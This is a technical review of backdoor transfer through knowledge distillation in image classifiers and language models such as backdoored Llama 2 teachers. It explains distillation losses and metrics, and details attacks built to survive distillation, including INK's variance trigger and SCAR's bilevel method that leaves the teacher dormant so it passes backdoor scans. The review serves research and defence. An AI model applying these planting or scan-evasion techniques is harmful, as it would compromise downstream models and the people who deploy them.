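# Backdoor Transfer Through Knowledge Distillation in Language Models and Image Classifiers

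## Distillation, backdoors and how transfer is measured

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a model shows only when a particular feature, the trigger, appears in the input. If somebody else trained the teacher, it may carry a backdoor, and the student may acquire it along with the teacher's skills.

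In most forms of distillation, the student receives only the teacher's outputs, never its weights, and a well-made backdoor leaves those outputs looking normal on ordinary inputs. Whether the backdoor transfers to the student depends on how much information the outputs carry beyond the teacher's visible answer.

### The distillation loss

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and usual form, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. A classifier assigns some probability to every wrong class. Given a photograph of a BMW, it might assign a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratios between these probabilities contain much of what the teacher has learned, and an ordinary label ("car") omits them.

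For one input $x$ with correct label $y$, the student minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,p_S^{1}(x)\big) + \alpha\,\tau^2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,p_S^{\tau}(x)\big), \qquad p_i^{\tau} = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

The $z_i$ are logits, the raw scores a network gives each class $i$. The softmax, the formula on the right, turns them into probabilities, which are $p_T$ for the teacher and $p_S$ for the student. A temperature $\tau$ above 1 flattens these probabilities. $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy with the label, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives to $y$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)=\sum_i P_i\log(P_i/Q_i)$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the label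 term and the teacher term. The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for the gradients of the teacher's term, which shrink roughly as $1/\tau^2$; without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms.

Take a classifier with three classes and a photograph of a cat. The logits below are invented, and $\tau$ is 2.

| Class | Teacher's logit | Teacher, τ = 1 | Teacher, τ = 2 | Student's logit | Student, τ = 1 | Student, τ = 2 |
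|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 5 | 0.946 | 0.766 | 3 | 0.844 | 0.629 |
| Dog | 2 | 0.047 | 0.171 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.140 |
| Truck | 0 | 0.006 | 0.063 | 1 | 0.114 | 0.231 |

The label term is $-\log 0.844 = 0.170$. The divergence at $\tau = 2$ is 0.104, and multiplying it by $\tau^2 = 4$ gives 0.415. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the loss is half the sum of the two terms, about 0.29.

Most of that loss comes from the teacher's term, although the student already has the right answer, because the student wrongly ranks truck above dog. The label's term doesn't correct this, since it pushes both wrong logits down. The teacher's term pushes the dog logit up, because the student gives dog 0.140 and the teacher gives it 0.171. This upward push (0.031) is larger than the label's downward push (0.021), so the dog logit rises. The temperature makes such differences large enough to learn from. In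 the three-class example of *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015), a temperature of 3 raises the probabilities of the two wrong classes from 0.04 and 0.01 to 0.22 and 0.14.

A backdoor could transfer in the same way. If the tampering has left the teacher with a slight bias towards the attacker's class on ordinary images, the soft probabilities pass that bias to the student, even though every label is correct.

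Hinton and colleagues distilled a classifier of handwritten digits after removing every 3 from the distillation data. The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. After they raised the student's bias for the class 3, it classified 98.6% of the threes correctly. A student can therefore learn about inputs that are absent from its data. The analogy with backdoors is imperfect, though. Other digits share strokes with a 3, so the teacher's probabilities on an 8 contain information about threes. If a trigger resembles nothing in the clean data, the teacher's probabilities on that data may contain no comparable information about it.

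### From one prediction to a whole text

A language model is a classifier too, but it classifies at every step. Its classes are tokens, the word fragments from which it builds text, and there are a great many of them: about 131,000 in *Ministral 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, define the loss at each position $t$ given the prefix $c_t = (x, y_{<t})$, which is the prompt $x$ and the response so far. Up to a constant that does not depend on the student, it is

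$$\ell(c_t) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid c_t)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid c_t)\big).$$

This is logit distillation: the student matches the teacher's whole distribution over next tokens. A response of 200 tokens then supplies some 26 million probabilities, where the cat photograph supplied three. (The name is slightly loose. Hinton and colleagues showed that the loss reduces to matching the logits themselves only at high temperature, with each set of logits centred on zero.)

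Sequence distillation needs far less access. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), a paper on machine translation, a trained teacher generates an output for each training input, and the student is trained on those outputs as ordinary data. The student gets one token per position and no probabilities. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) explains that this compresses the teacher's behaviour over whole sequences into simpler targets, which often makes the supervision less ambiguous. It is also a much narrower channel for a backdoor, because a slight bias towards a forbidden response may shift the probabilities at every position without ever changing which token the teacher writes.

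Feature distillation trains the student to reproduce the teacher's internal activations. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, classify distillation methods by the access to the teacher they require. Black-box methods use only its text, grey-box methods use its logits, and white-box methods use its features. Work on images also includes methods that preserve the relations between examples, such as which images the teacher represents as similar.

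All of these leave open where the prefixes come from. If the student trains only on text that the teacher or a human wrote, it learns what to do after somebody else's words, whereas in use it has to continue from its own, mistakes included. Song and Zheng cite a result from imitation learning in which a small error rate on the expert's states can, in the worst case, produce a total cost that grows with the square of the sequence length. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the responses while the teacher scores each token. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, who found backdoors passing more strongly this way than by older methods, use the loss

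$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)\right],$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over responses that the student writes.

Reverse KL swaps the order of the two distributions in forward KL. It penalises the student for putting probability on tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, whereas forward KL penalises the student for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher.

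A version that takes less compute uses only the teacher's probability for the sampled token. If the student wrote a token to which it gave probability 0.20 and the teacher gives 0.02, the score is $\log(0.02/0.20) = -2.3$ and training makes the token rarer. The score doesn't indicate which token should replace it. Song and Zheng point out that an alternative that is more probable under the teacher, but has almost no probability under the student, receives little direct correction. A backdoor's target behaviour is often such an alternative at the start of training.

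### Who distils models now

Developers of open models routinely use distillation. Mistral trained all three sizes of Ministral 3 (3, 8 and 14 billion parameters) by logit distillation from a 24-billion-parameter parent, using forward KL with no label term, and distilled again from a stronger model during fine-tuning. The students began as pruned copies of the parent, so a backdoor in the parent could also have reached them through the copied weights. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six smaller models trained first on text generated by larger Qwen models and then on-policy on the larger models' logits. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) credits the same approach for its small vision-language models. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) gives a second-hand account that Google used distillation in both pretraining and instruction tuning of Gemma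 3.

In 2026 developers also began using distillation to combine several specialist models, such as ones trained for mathematics or coding, into one general model, rather than to make a model smaller. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing an earlier stage of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses twelve teachers and *Motif 3* (2026) uses seven. DeepSeek-V4 and Solar Open 2 match probabilities across the full vocabulary, while Motif 3 uses only the sampled token's probability. In *GLM-5* (2026), distillation is the final training stage and uses checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers to restore skills that those stages had eroded.

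These reports cover individual model families and don't give the share of all models that developers distil. They also show that the makers of Ministral 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Solar Open 2 and Motif 3 distilled from their own models, a point that papers on attacks tend to omit. To plant a backdoor, an outsider would have to corrupt these developers' data or break into their pipelines. Smaller developers who download a teacher from a public repository are more exposed, and most attack research assumes this case.

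### What counts as a backdoor

Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, give a definition for classifiers. Let $K_{\theta^\star}$ be the classifier after tampering, $\eta$ the trigger, $x\oplus\eta$ the input with the trigger applied, and $y_t$ the label that the attacker wants. The model has a backdoor if

$$\Pr\big[K_{\theta^\star}(x)=y\big]\ge 1-\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr\big[K_{\theta^\star}(x\oplus\eta)=y_t\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

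for small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The first condition keeps the model accurate on clean inputs, and the second makes the trigger work. An image classifier that recognises cats and dogs properly, but labels any picture "truck" once a small coloured square appears in the corner, meets both. For text, a target behaviour takes the place of the target label. In the experiments of Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, the target is a fixed refusal: the teacher answers ordinary requests, but refuses them when they contain a rare two-letter string.

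An adversarial perturbation can have the same visible effect as a backdoor trigger, but it misleads a model nobody has tampered with by exploiting weaknesses left by ordinary training. Wang and Zhao therefore add a third condition, that the trigger should only rarely produce $y_t$ on a benign model. This makes the benign-model control, in which the trigger is applied to a model with no backdoor, part of the definition. The control matters for distillation because some image attacks use as their trigger a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that misleads a model on most inputs. A student may then appear to inherit a weakness that it would have had anyway.

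A general bias, unlike a backdoor, has no trigger. If a teacher praises one company in every relevant answer, its student will probably do so too, but anyone who inspects the distillation data can find the slant. De Muri and colleagues distinguish backdoors from biases on this basis, because a backdoor gives the user nothing comparable to notice when prompts are clean.

Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one. Unlike knowledge distillation, it does not need a teacher model for a student to imitate.

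### Measuring what the student inherited

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. The false trigger rate is the same share for inputs without the trigger. Fu and colleagues define the conditional gap as the attack success rate minus the false trigger rate.

Attack success alone can overstate how much of a backdoor survives distillation, because it does not measure how often the model gives harmful answers without the trigger. Suppose a teacher gives harmful answers to 95% of triggered prompts and 5% of clean ones, while its distilled student does so for 60% and 45%. The student has kept almost two thirds of the teacher's attack success rate (60 of 95), but only a sixth of the gap between triggered and clean prompts (15 points of 90). Most of its misbehaviour is a general loss of safety, which is a real but separate problem. A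 student at 60% and 5% would have a gap of 55 points, but readers could not distinguish the two students if a paper reported only attack success. Small test sets also make the gap uncertain. With 300 independent prompts in each condition, sampling error alone puts the 15-point gap anywhere from about 7 to 23 points.

Distillation can raise the false trigger rate even without an attacker. When De Muri and colleagues distilled from a clean teacher, the students gave harmful answers to about 10% of untriggered harmful requests, and to about 20% when the distillation data was mathematics. A fair test therefore has to compare the backdoored teacher's student with a clean teacher's student.

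Even a wide conditional gap leaves open what sets the behaviour off. Sumit and colleagues measure this with selectivity,

$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j,$$

where $A$ is the rate at which the exact trigger produces the target and $C_j$ the rate for the $j$-th of six control strings of the same length. One set of their teachers refused 99.5% of requests that ended in the trigger and 0.3% of clean ones, a gap of 99 points. They also refused 99.0% of requests that ended in a control string, so their selectivity was 0.005. Those teachers had learned to refuse after almost any odd two-letter ending. Selectivity has a blind spot of its own, since it can fall because the backdoor failed to transfer or because it transferred and became broader. Only the underlying rates separate those cases.

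Success rates from different papers are also not directly comparable, because the papers count successes differently. De Muri and colleagues had a language model judge whether each of 300 responses was harmful. Sumit and colleagues counted a response only if it began with the exact refusal, which leaves out paraphrases.

### Who controls what

Experiments on backdoors and distillation fall into four situations, and results from one often do not carry over to another.

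| Situation | Teacher | Prompts | Responses | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored teacher, clean prompts | Attacker | User | The teacher, the student or an existing dataset supplies them; the attacker cannot edit them | User |
| Backdoored teacher, some triggered prompts | Attacker | User, except for a small share with the trigger | As above, but the trigger can now activate the teacher's backdoor | User |
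| Clean teacher, poisoned data | User or an honest third party | Attacker for the poisoned share, user for the rest | Attacker for the poisoned share | User |
| Attacker runs the distillation | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker; the user receives only the finished student |

An attacker who runs the whole distillation process does not face the usual problem of getting a backdoor to transfer, because distillation is then just another way to build a backdoored model. Poisoning the data while the teacher is clean is close to ordinary data poisoning. But if the student is also trained to match the teacher's probabilities, this pushes it back towards normal behaviour on the examples the attacker altered.

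When an attack uses both a backdoored teacher and some triggered prompts, the attacker needs a way to get the trigger into the user's data. Fu and colleagues suppose that the user may take a dataset offered alongside the model, while Sumit and colleagues suppose that part of the corpus comes from sources an attacker can influence. Only 5% of prompts contained the trigger in the main experiments of Sumit and colleagues, and as few as 0.5% did in those of Fu and colleagues. A student might learn the backdoor from the triggered examples alone, so it is hard to tell whether the backdoor came from the teacher. Sumit and colleagues therefore also trained students on the same prompts with no teacher.

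Clean prompts give the attacker the fewest options, but papers on this setting still differ in what they assume the attacker knows. De Muri and colleagues let the attacker anticipate which public datasets the user is likely to choose. Wang and Zhao assume only that the attacker's data resembles the user's, with no access to the user's data and no knowledge of the student's architecture or training settings. In both cases, the full trigger appears during distillation only by accident, if at all, so the backdoor can reach the student only through the teacher's responses to inputs without the full trigger.

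## Ordinary backdoors distilled on clean data

An ordinary backdoor is one designed without distillation in mind. When researchers distil a teacher containing such a backdoor on clean data, the backdoor mostly does not transfer to the student, in both image classifiers and language models. The evidence for image classifiers is broader, though it includes a striking exception. The evidence for language models comes mainly from one experiment, only part of which is a hard test.

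### Distillation as a cure

Early work used the failure of backdoors to transfer as a defence. In *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation*, Yoshida and Fujino (2020) proposed distilling a backdoored image classifier on clean images and using the student instead. The images need no labels, because the teacher supplies them. They reasoned that clean images never activate the backdoor, so the student learns only the teacher's legitimate knowledge. They reported that the student performed as well as a model that never had a backdoor.

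In a companion paper, *Countermeasure and Identifying Poison Data against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2020), they also used the student to find the tampered training images, by comparing its classifications with the teacher's. On an image with the trigger, the teacher gives the attacker's label, while a student without the backdoor should give the true one. (Neural attention distillation, a later defence, swaps the roles: the backdoored model becomes the student, and a cleaner teacher guides its retraining.)

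There is an exact version of the argument that clean images cannot transmit a backdoor. Let $T$ be a clean teacher, $T^\star$ a backdoored one and $D$ the set of distillation images. If $p_{T^\star}(x)=p_T(x)$ for every $x$ in $D$, then

$$\sum_{x\in D} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{T^\star}(x)\,\|\,p_S(x)\big)=\sum_{x\in D} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{T}(x)\,\|\,p_S(x)\big)$$

for any student $S$. Both teachers then give the student the same loss, so two students that start from the same weights and see the images in the same order will end up identical. The trouble is the premise, since tampering can leave a slight bias in the teacher's smaller probabilities. Whether an ordinary backdoor leaves enough of one to matter is something only experiments can settle.

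### Four image attacks in four settings

In *INK*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023) consider a developer who trains a teacher on a large dataset of uncertain origin, then distils it on a smaller, trusted dataset. They designed an attack to survive this distillation, using a natural statistical property of images as its trigger, and compared it with four existing attacks that are hard for people to see. WaNet warps the image slightly, and LIRA uses optimisation to find a faint perturbation. SAA and NARCISSUS poison training images without changing the labels, so someone checking the labels finds nothing wrong.

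The teachers were 18-layer networks that classified images from either CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) or GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). All figures in the table are attack success rates in per cent.

| Dataset | Attack | Teacher | Student, same architecture and data | Student, different architecture | Student, different data | Student, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
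| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 98.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | LIRA | 95.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | SAA | 78.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | NARCISSUS | 99.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| GTSRB | WaNet | 95.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | – | 0.8 |
| GTSRB | LIRA | 98.7 | 2.6 | 0.4 | – | 1.3 |
| GTSRB | SAA | 90.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | – | 1.7 |
| GTSRB | NARCISSUS | 99.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | – | 1.3 |

No student's attack success rate exceeded 3.5%. On CIFAR-10, this is close to what ordinary mistakes would produce. The teachers classified about 86% of clean images correctly. If a student of similar accuracy spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would assign about 1.6% of images to the attacker's class even without a backdoor.

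The settings are less varied than they sound. CINIC-10, the "different" dataset, contains CIFAR-10 images alongside others from ImageNet. For traffic signs, Liu and colleagues list the same architecture and dataset for the "different task" as for the standard setting. Still, the result hardly changes across the settings. They explain this much as Yoshida and Fujino do: these attacks depend on getting triggered images into the training data, but the attacker cannot reach the trusted dataset, and the teacher behaves normally on everything in it.

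### When the clean images come from elsewhere

In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested ten ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10. Their teachers followed the trigger on 94% to 100% of images. When they distilled each teacher into a smaller student with 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, the students' attack success ranged from 0% to 17.8%, with five of the ten below 4%.

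The top of that range is too high to dismiss as ordinary error. These students classified only 69% to 79% of clean images correctly, 13 to 22 points below their teachers, which is a real loss if one distils purely for safety. By the same arithmetic as before, errors alone would put 2% to 3% of images in the attacker's class. The student at 17.8% had a teacher whose trigger was an eight-by-eight-pixel pattern. Its result may reflect partial transfer, but the pattern covers a sixteenth of a CIFAR-10 image and might confuse even a weak classifier that never had a backdoored teacher. Distinguishing these explanations would require a benign-model control.

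Hong and colleagues then distilled the same teachers without any images like those in the original training set, as users must when privacy rules or licences deny them access to it. Two of their methods generate synthetic images, and the third cuts patches out of a single unrelated picture. Nobody planted a trigger in any of these images, but each method transferred between three and eight of the ten backdoors with a success rate above 90%. When the trigger was a small grid in the corner of the picture, the student's attack success rate was 4.3% after distillation on clean CIFAR-10 images, 96.9% after distillation on images from one of the generators, and 99.6% after distillation on the patches. On traffic signs, the same type of trigger had a success rate of 0.3% with clean data and 99.5% with synthetic images.

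For synthetic images the reason is fairly clear. The generator $P$ searches for images on which teacher and student disagree,

$$\max_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x)\big)\right],$$

and a backdoored teacher disagrees sharply with a clean student wherever something like the trigger is present. So the search can rediscover the trigger, and the student then trains on it.

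The results with patches are harder to explain because the teacher plays no part in choosing the patches. Hong and colleagues conclude that distillation can transfer a backdoor through the teacher's probabilities alone, without any trigger in the data. This is probably right for some of the attacks, but they note that one of their triggers looks much like random noise, which the heavy processing of the patches might imitate by chance. Unfamiliar data also does not transfer every backdoor. With the first generator, three attacks whose triggers spread thinly over the whole image reached at most 17.5%.

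The data that protected these students contained no planted triggers and also resembled the data from which the teacher learned its legitimate task, so "clean" has to mean both.

### Six backdoored Llama 2 teachers

De Muri and colleagues knew of no earlier test on language models that generate text. They began with six backdoored versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Five came from *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a public benchmark of backdoor attacks. Their triggers included a rare made-up word, a group of words inserted together, and a phrase stating the year. The sixth, RLHF-p, came from researchers who had planted the backdoor by poisoning the human ratings used to fine-tune the model. The target behaviour of all six was to answer harmful requests that the model would normally refuse.

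De Muri and colleagues distilled each teacher into a clean 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model, using logit distillation on Alpaca, a general-purpose instruction dataset. They then tested every teacher and student on 300 harmful requests, with and without the trigger. All figures below are percentages, and the conditional gaps are differences between the other columns.

| Attack | Teacher, false triggers | Teacher, attack success | Teacher, gap | Student, false triggers | Student, attack success | Student, gap |
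|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.7 | 23.3 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 0.7 | −2.3 |
| MTBA | 5.0 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| CTBA | 5.3 | 36.7 | 31.4 | 4.3 | 3.7 | −0.6 |
| Sleeper | 4.7 | 21.0 | 16.3 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| VPI | 3.3 | 19.3 | 16.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| RLHF-p | 12.7 | 93.3 | 80.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

Every student stayed below 6%, and in three of them the trigger did not increase the rate of harmful answers. De Muri and colleagues conclude that existing backdoors, in their standard form, do not reliably transfer when the distillation data is clean.

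The first five teachers are a poor basis for that conclusion because their backdoors were weak. Their triggers worked on only 10% to 37% of requests, whereas the image teachers above mostly exceeded 90%. The VPI student's gap of 3.0 points is nearly a fifth of its teacher's 16.0-point gap. With 300 requests in each condition, the sampling error on such a gap is about 3 points either way, so this student may have inherited none of the backdoor or a third of it.

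A backdoor that does transfer gives some idea of what the test could have detected. With a composite trigger of common words, De Muri and colleagues got a Llama 2 teacher to 96.3% and its Llama 2 student to 25.3%, and after subtracting false triggers the student kept 22% of the teacher's gap. If the six existing backdoors had transferred in the same proportion, the MTBA, Sleeper and VPI students would have had gaps of about 1, 3.5 and 3.5 points. What they had was 0, 2 and 3, which is no evidence against transfer at that rate. BadNets and CTBA should have produced gaps of about 4.5 and 7 points, and both came out below zero, so they count for something. (The comparison assumes that a student's gap grows in proportion to its teacher's, which nobody has established.)

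RLHF-p is the strongest test of transfer, and its student did not acquire the backdoor. The student gave six harmful answers out of 300 with the trigger and four without, a gap of 0.7 points. At the same rate of transfer, the gap would have been about 17 points. The student did copy its teacher closely enough to match its reduced score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Both scored 0.38, while the unmodified Llama 2 model scored 0.46 and the students of the other five teachers, trained on the same Alpaca prompts, scored 0.45 or 0.46.

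This evidence comes from only one strong teacher, which was unusual because it gave harmful answers to 12.7% of requests even without the trigger. De Muri and colleagues point out that this might have put off a user who sampled its output. The student didn't inherit this tendency either.

The experiment also covers only one target behaviour, harmful compliance, and one distillation set. *BackdoorLLM* includes backdoors that slant an answer's sentiment or force a refusal, but De Muri and colleagues tested none of these in their baseline. Harmful compliance may be especially hard to transmit by accident. The students had already learned to refuse harmful requests before distillation, and a general instruction set contains little that would undo that training.

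### Are rare triggers the reason?

De Muri and colleagues searched the Alpaca instructions for the triggers' tokens and found them in at most about 1% of instructions. Attackers choose rare triggers deliberately, because a backdoor triggered by a common word would activate in normal use and be noticed. But this rarity also means that the student sees almost no examples of how the teacher reacts to the trigger and so, on this account, receives no signal about the backdoor.

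The best evidence for the account comes from their own composite trigger. They removed from Alpaca every example that contained any of the trigger's words, then put the examples back in stages and distilled a new student at each stage. The backdoor transferred more strongly as more examples contained at least one of the words. The dataset also grew at each stage, so word frequency wasn't the only thing that changed, but the trend appeared for two quite different target behaviours.

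For the six existing attacks, though, the explanation remains a plausible inference. De Muri and colleagues did not vary how often those triggers occurred, and rarity may not have been the only obstacle. A backdoor for harmful compliance changes how the teacher responds to harmful requests. If the trigger appears in a request for a pasta recipe, the teacher can give the recipe, as it would have anyway. Even a common trigger might therefore teach the student little, unless it also shifts the teacher's probabilities on harmless prompts.

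Wang and Zhao suggest a different cause, with the image results of Liu and colleagues in mind. Attackers usually train the backdoor and the legitimate task together. Wang and Zhao suppose that at large learning rates the network learns them as two separate tasks, so its outputs on clean images contain almost no trace of the backdoor. The two accounts are compatible, because a missing trigger matters only if the backdoor doesn't affect the teacher's behaviour on other inputs, and separation of the two tasks would explain why it doesn't. An attacker could respond to the first account by choosing a trigger whose parts are common in the distillation data, and to the second by implanting the backdoor in a way that ties it to the legitimate task.

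Neither account, in its simple form, fits the patch experiment by Hong and colleagues. Those teachers learned the backdoor and the legitimate task together, from data in which 10% of the images were poisoned, and the patches contained no planted trigger, yet some of the backdoors transferred almost completely. Perhaps the separation holds only on familiar images, though Hong and colleagues did not test this. A meaningless patch gives the teacher fewer legitimate features to use than a photograph of a dog does, so the backdoor's changes to the network may have more influence on the probabilities.

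In both image and language experiments, an ordinary backdoor usually leaves little measurable trace in the student when the distillation data is normal and the trigger is absent or very rare in it. The image evidence comes from many strong teachers. The language evidence comes largely from RLHF-p, and later work casts doubt on the claim for language models. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers that refused nearly every triggered prompt. They found that even rare triggers could partly transfer when students matched the teacher's probabilities, although they added no triggers to the distillation prompts.

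## Image-classifier backdoors designed to survive distillation

Since ordinary backdoors rarely reach a student through clean images, several groups have designed backdoors for exactly that purpose. This section covers four designs for image classifiers: ADBA, INK, SCAR and BackWeak. In each of them the attacker tampers with the teacher or its training data and cannot touch the images on which the user distils. (*How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) covers the reverse case, in which the teacher is clean and the attacker poisons the distillation images.)

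The reported success rates in the student are often above 90%. However, the ADBA and SCAR triggers can also mislead models that nobody has tampered with, which is good reason to doubt that the student inherited much of a backdoor in those two attacks.

### ADBA: a rehearsal with a shadow student

An attacker who publishes a teacher does not know which student the user will train. Ge, Wang and colleagues addressed this problem in *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021), the first work to design a backdoor to survive distillation. The attacker distils the teacher into a shadow student, which stands in for the user's student. The attacker also optimises the trigger instead of fixing its pattern in advance, searching for a teacher and trigger whose backdoor still works after distillation. A penalty limits how much the trigger alters the image.

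ADBA assumes the attacker fully controls the teacher's training. Wang and Zhao point out that it also assumes the attacker and user share a dataset, which favors the attacker.

Ge and colleagues did not release their code, so Wang and Zhao wrote their own version and tested it with ResNet-34 as the teacher. On CIFAR-10, the teacher followed the trigger on 97.6% of images. Three smaller students (MobileNet-V2, ShuffleNet-V2 and DenseNet-121) followed it on 92% to 96% after logit distillation. On ImageNet-50, a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the teacher reached 90.1% and the students 54% to 62%.

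### INK: a trigger that clean images already contain

Liu and colleagues blame the failure of ordinary attacks on the absence of the trigger from the trusted dataset used for distillation. INK therefore uses a property that images there already have, namely how much their brightness varies. For an image with $n$ greyscale pixels $g_j$ and mean brightness $\bar g$, the trigger is a high value of

$$V(x)=\frac{a}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(g_j-\bar g)^2,$$

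where $a$ is a constant that scales the result. With $a=1$, an image whose pixels are half at brightness 60 and half at 180 has a variance of about 3,600. Stretching the contrast to 30 and 210 raises it to about 8,100, though the picture still shows the same thing. An attacker activates the backdoor by pushing an image's variance over a threshold.

INK's attacker needs less power than ADBA's. Liu and colleagues assume only that the attacker can poison a small part of the large, untrusted dataset on which the developer trains the teacher. The attacker does not know the architecture and takes no part in the training or distillation. One version of INK changes the labels of high-variance images to the target class, and its success rate stayed above 98% after distillation. Another perturbs selected images without changing their labels, so that the teacher learns to rely on variance instead of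 the usual features.

Some photographs in the trusted dataset have high variance even though nobody added the trigger to them, and the teacher's probabilities on those photographs lean towards the attacker's class. The student has little to learn from if very few natural images exceed the threshold. But if many do, the teacher misclassifies them and its owner may notice. Correct labels in the distillation loss would also counteract the teacher's influence on those images.

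### SCAR: a backdoor that is dormant in the teacher

ADBA and INK leave a working backdoor in the teacher, where a careful inspection might find it. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) aims to produce a backdoor in the student without leaving one in the teacher. In its threat model, an attacker uploads a teacher to a public repository, which scans it for backdoors before releasing it. The attacker controls the teacher's training but does not know which scan the repository will run or how the user will distil the teacher.

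Their attack, SCAR, solves one optimisation problem inside another, which is why they call it bilevel. Let $\lambda$ be the teacher's weights, $\omega$ the shadow student's weights, $\eta$ the trigger and $y_t$ the target class. With every term weighted equally, as in their experiments, the attacker solves

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{\lambda}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[&\mathrm{CE}\big(y,p_T(x)\big)+\mathrm{CE}\big(y,p_T(x\oplus\eta)\big)+\mathrm{CE}\big(y,p_S(x)\big)+\mathrm{CE}\big(y_t,p_S(x\oplus\eta)\big)\Big]\\ \text{where}\quad &\omega(\lambda)=\arg\min_{\omega}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(y,p_S(x)\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x)\big)\Big].\end{aligned}$$

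The first two terms make the teacher classify every image correctly, with or without the trigger. The next two make the shadow student correct on clean images and wrong on triggered ones. The second line requires the shadow student to be the result of ordinary distillation on clean images, so the attacker can influence the student only through the teacher's probabilities on those images.

To improve the teacher, the attacker has to know how a small change in $\lambda$ would alter the student at the end of distillation. Chen and colleagues calculate this with implicit differentiation. When distillation ends, the gradient of the student's loss is zero. If the teacher changes slightly, the student's parameters have to shift until the gradient is zero again, and the second derivatives of the loss give the direction of the shift. Computing this exactly takes too much computation for a neural network,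 so they approximate it with repeated small updates. Preparing one teacher on a single graphics card took them about 21 hours for CIFAR-10 and 59 hours for their own 50-class ImageNet subset.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent after logit distillation from ResNet-50 into three lightweight students. Masked ADBA is a comparison attack built by Chen and colleagues. They fine-tuned an ADBA teacher until the correct class scored just above the target class on triggered images, hoping that distillation would make the target class score higher again.

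| Version | Dataset | Teacher | MobileNet-V2 | ShuffleNet-V2 | EfficientViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAR | CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 86.3 |
| SCAR without the shadow student | CIFAR-10 | 2.6 | 82.9 | 51.6 | 31.4 |
| SCAR with a white patch as trigger | CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Masked ADBA | CIFAR-10 | 6.9 | 92.9 | 81.0 | 30.6 |
| SCAR | ImageNet subset | 2.1 | 81.7 | 72.9 | 53.6 |
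| Masked ADBA | ImageNet subset | 2.5 | 45.4 | 37.5 | 13.3 |

SCAR also worked with two other teacher architectures on CIFAR-10, where the students' rates ranged from 73% to almost 100%. Distilling the ResNet-50 teacher on CINIC-10 reduced MobileNet-V2's rate to between 55% and 76%. Chen and colleagues report no error bars.

A clean scan of such a teacher is weak evidence that its student will have no backdoor. Many scanners search for a small change to the input that sends most images to one class, and SCAR trains the teacher to resist exactly that change. The scanner may well be right to pass the teacher, which has no working backdoor. But the user will deploy the student, which does not exist at the time of the scan and whose behaviour also depends on how the user distils the teacher.

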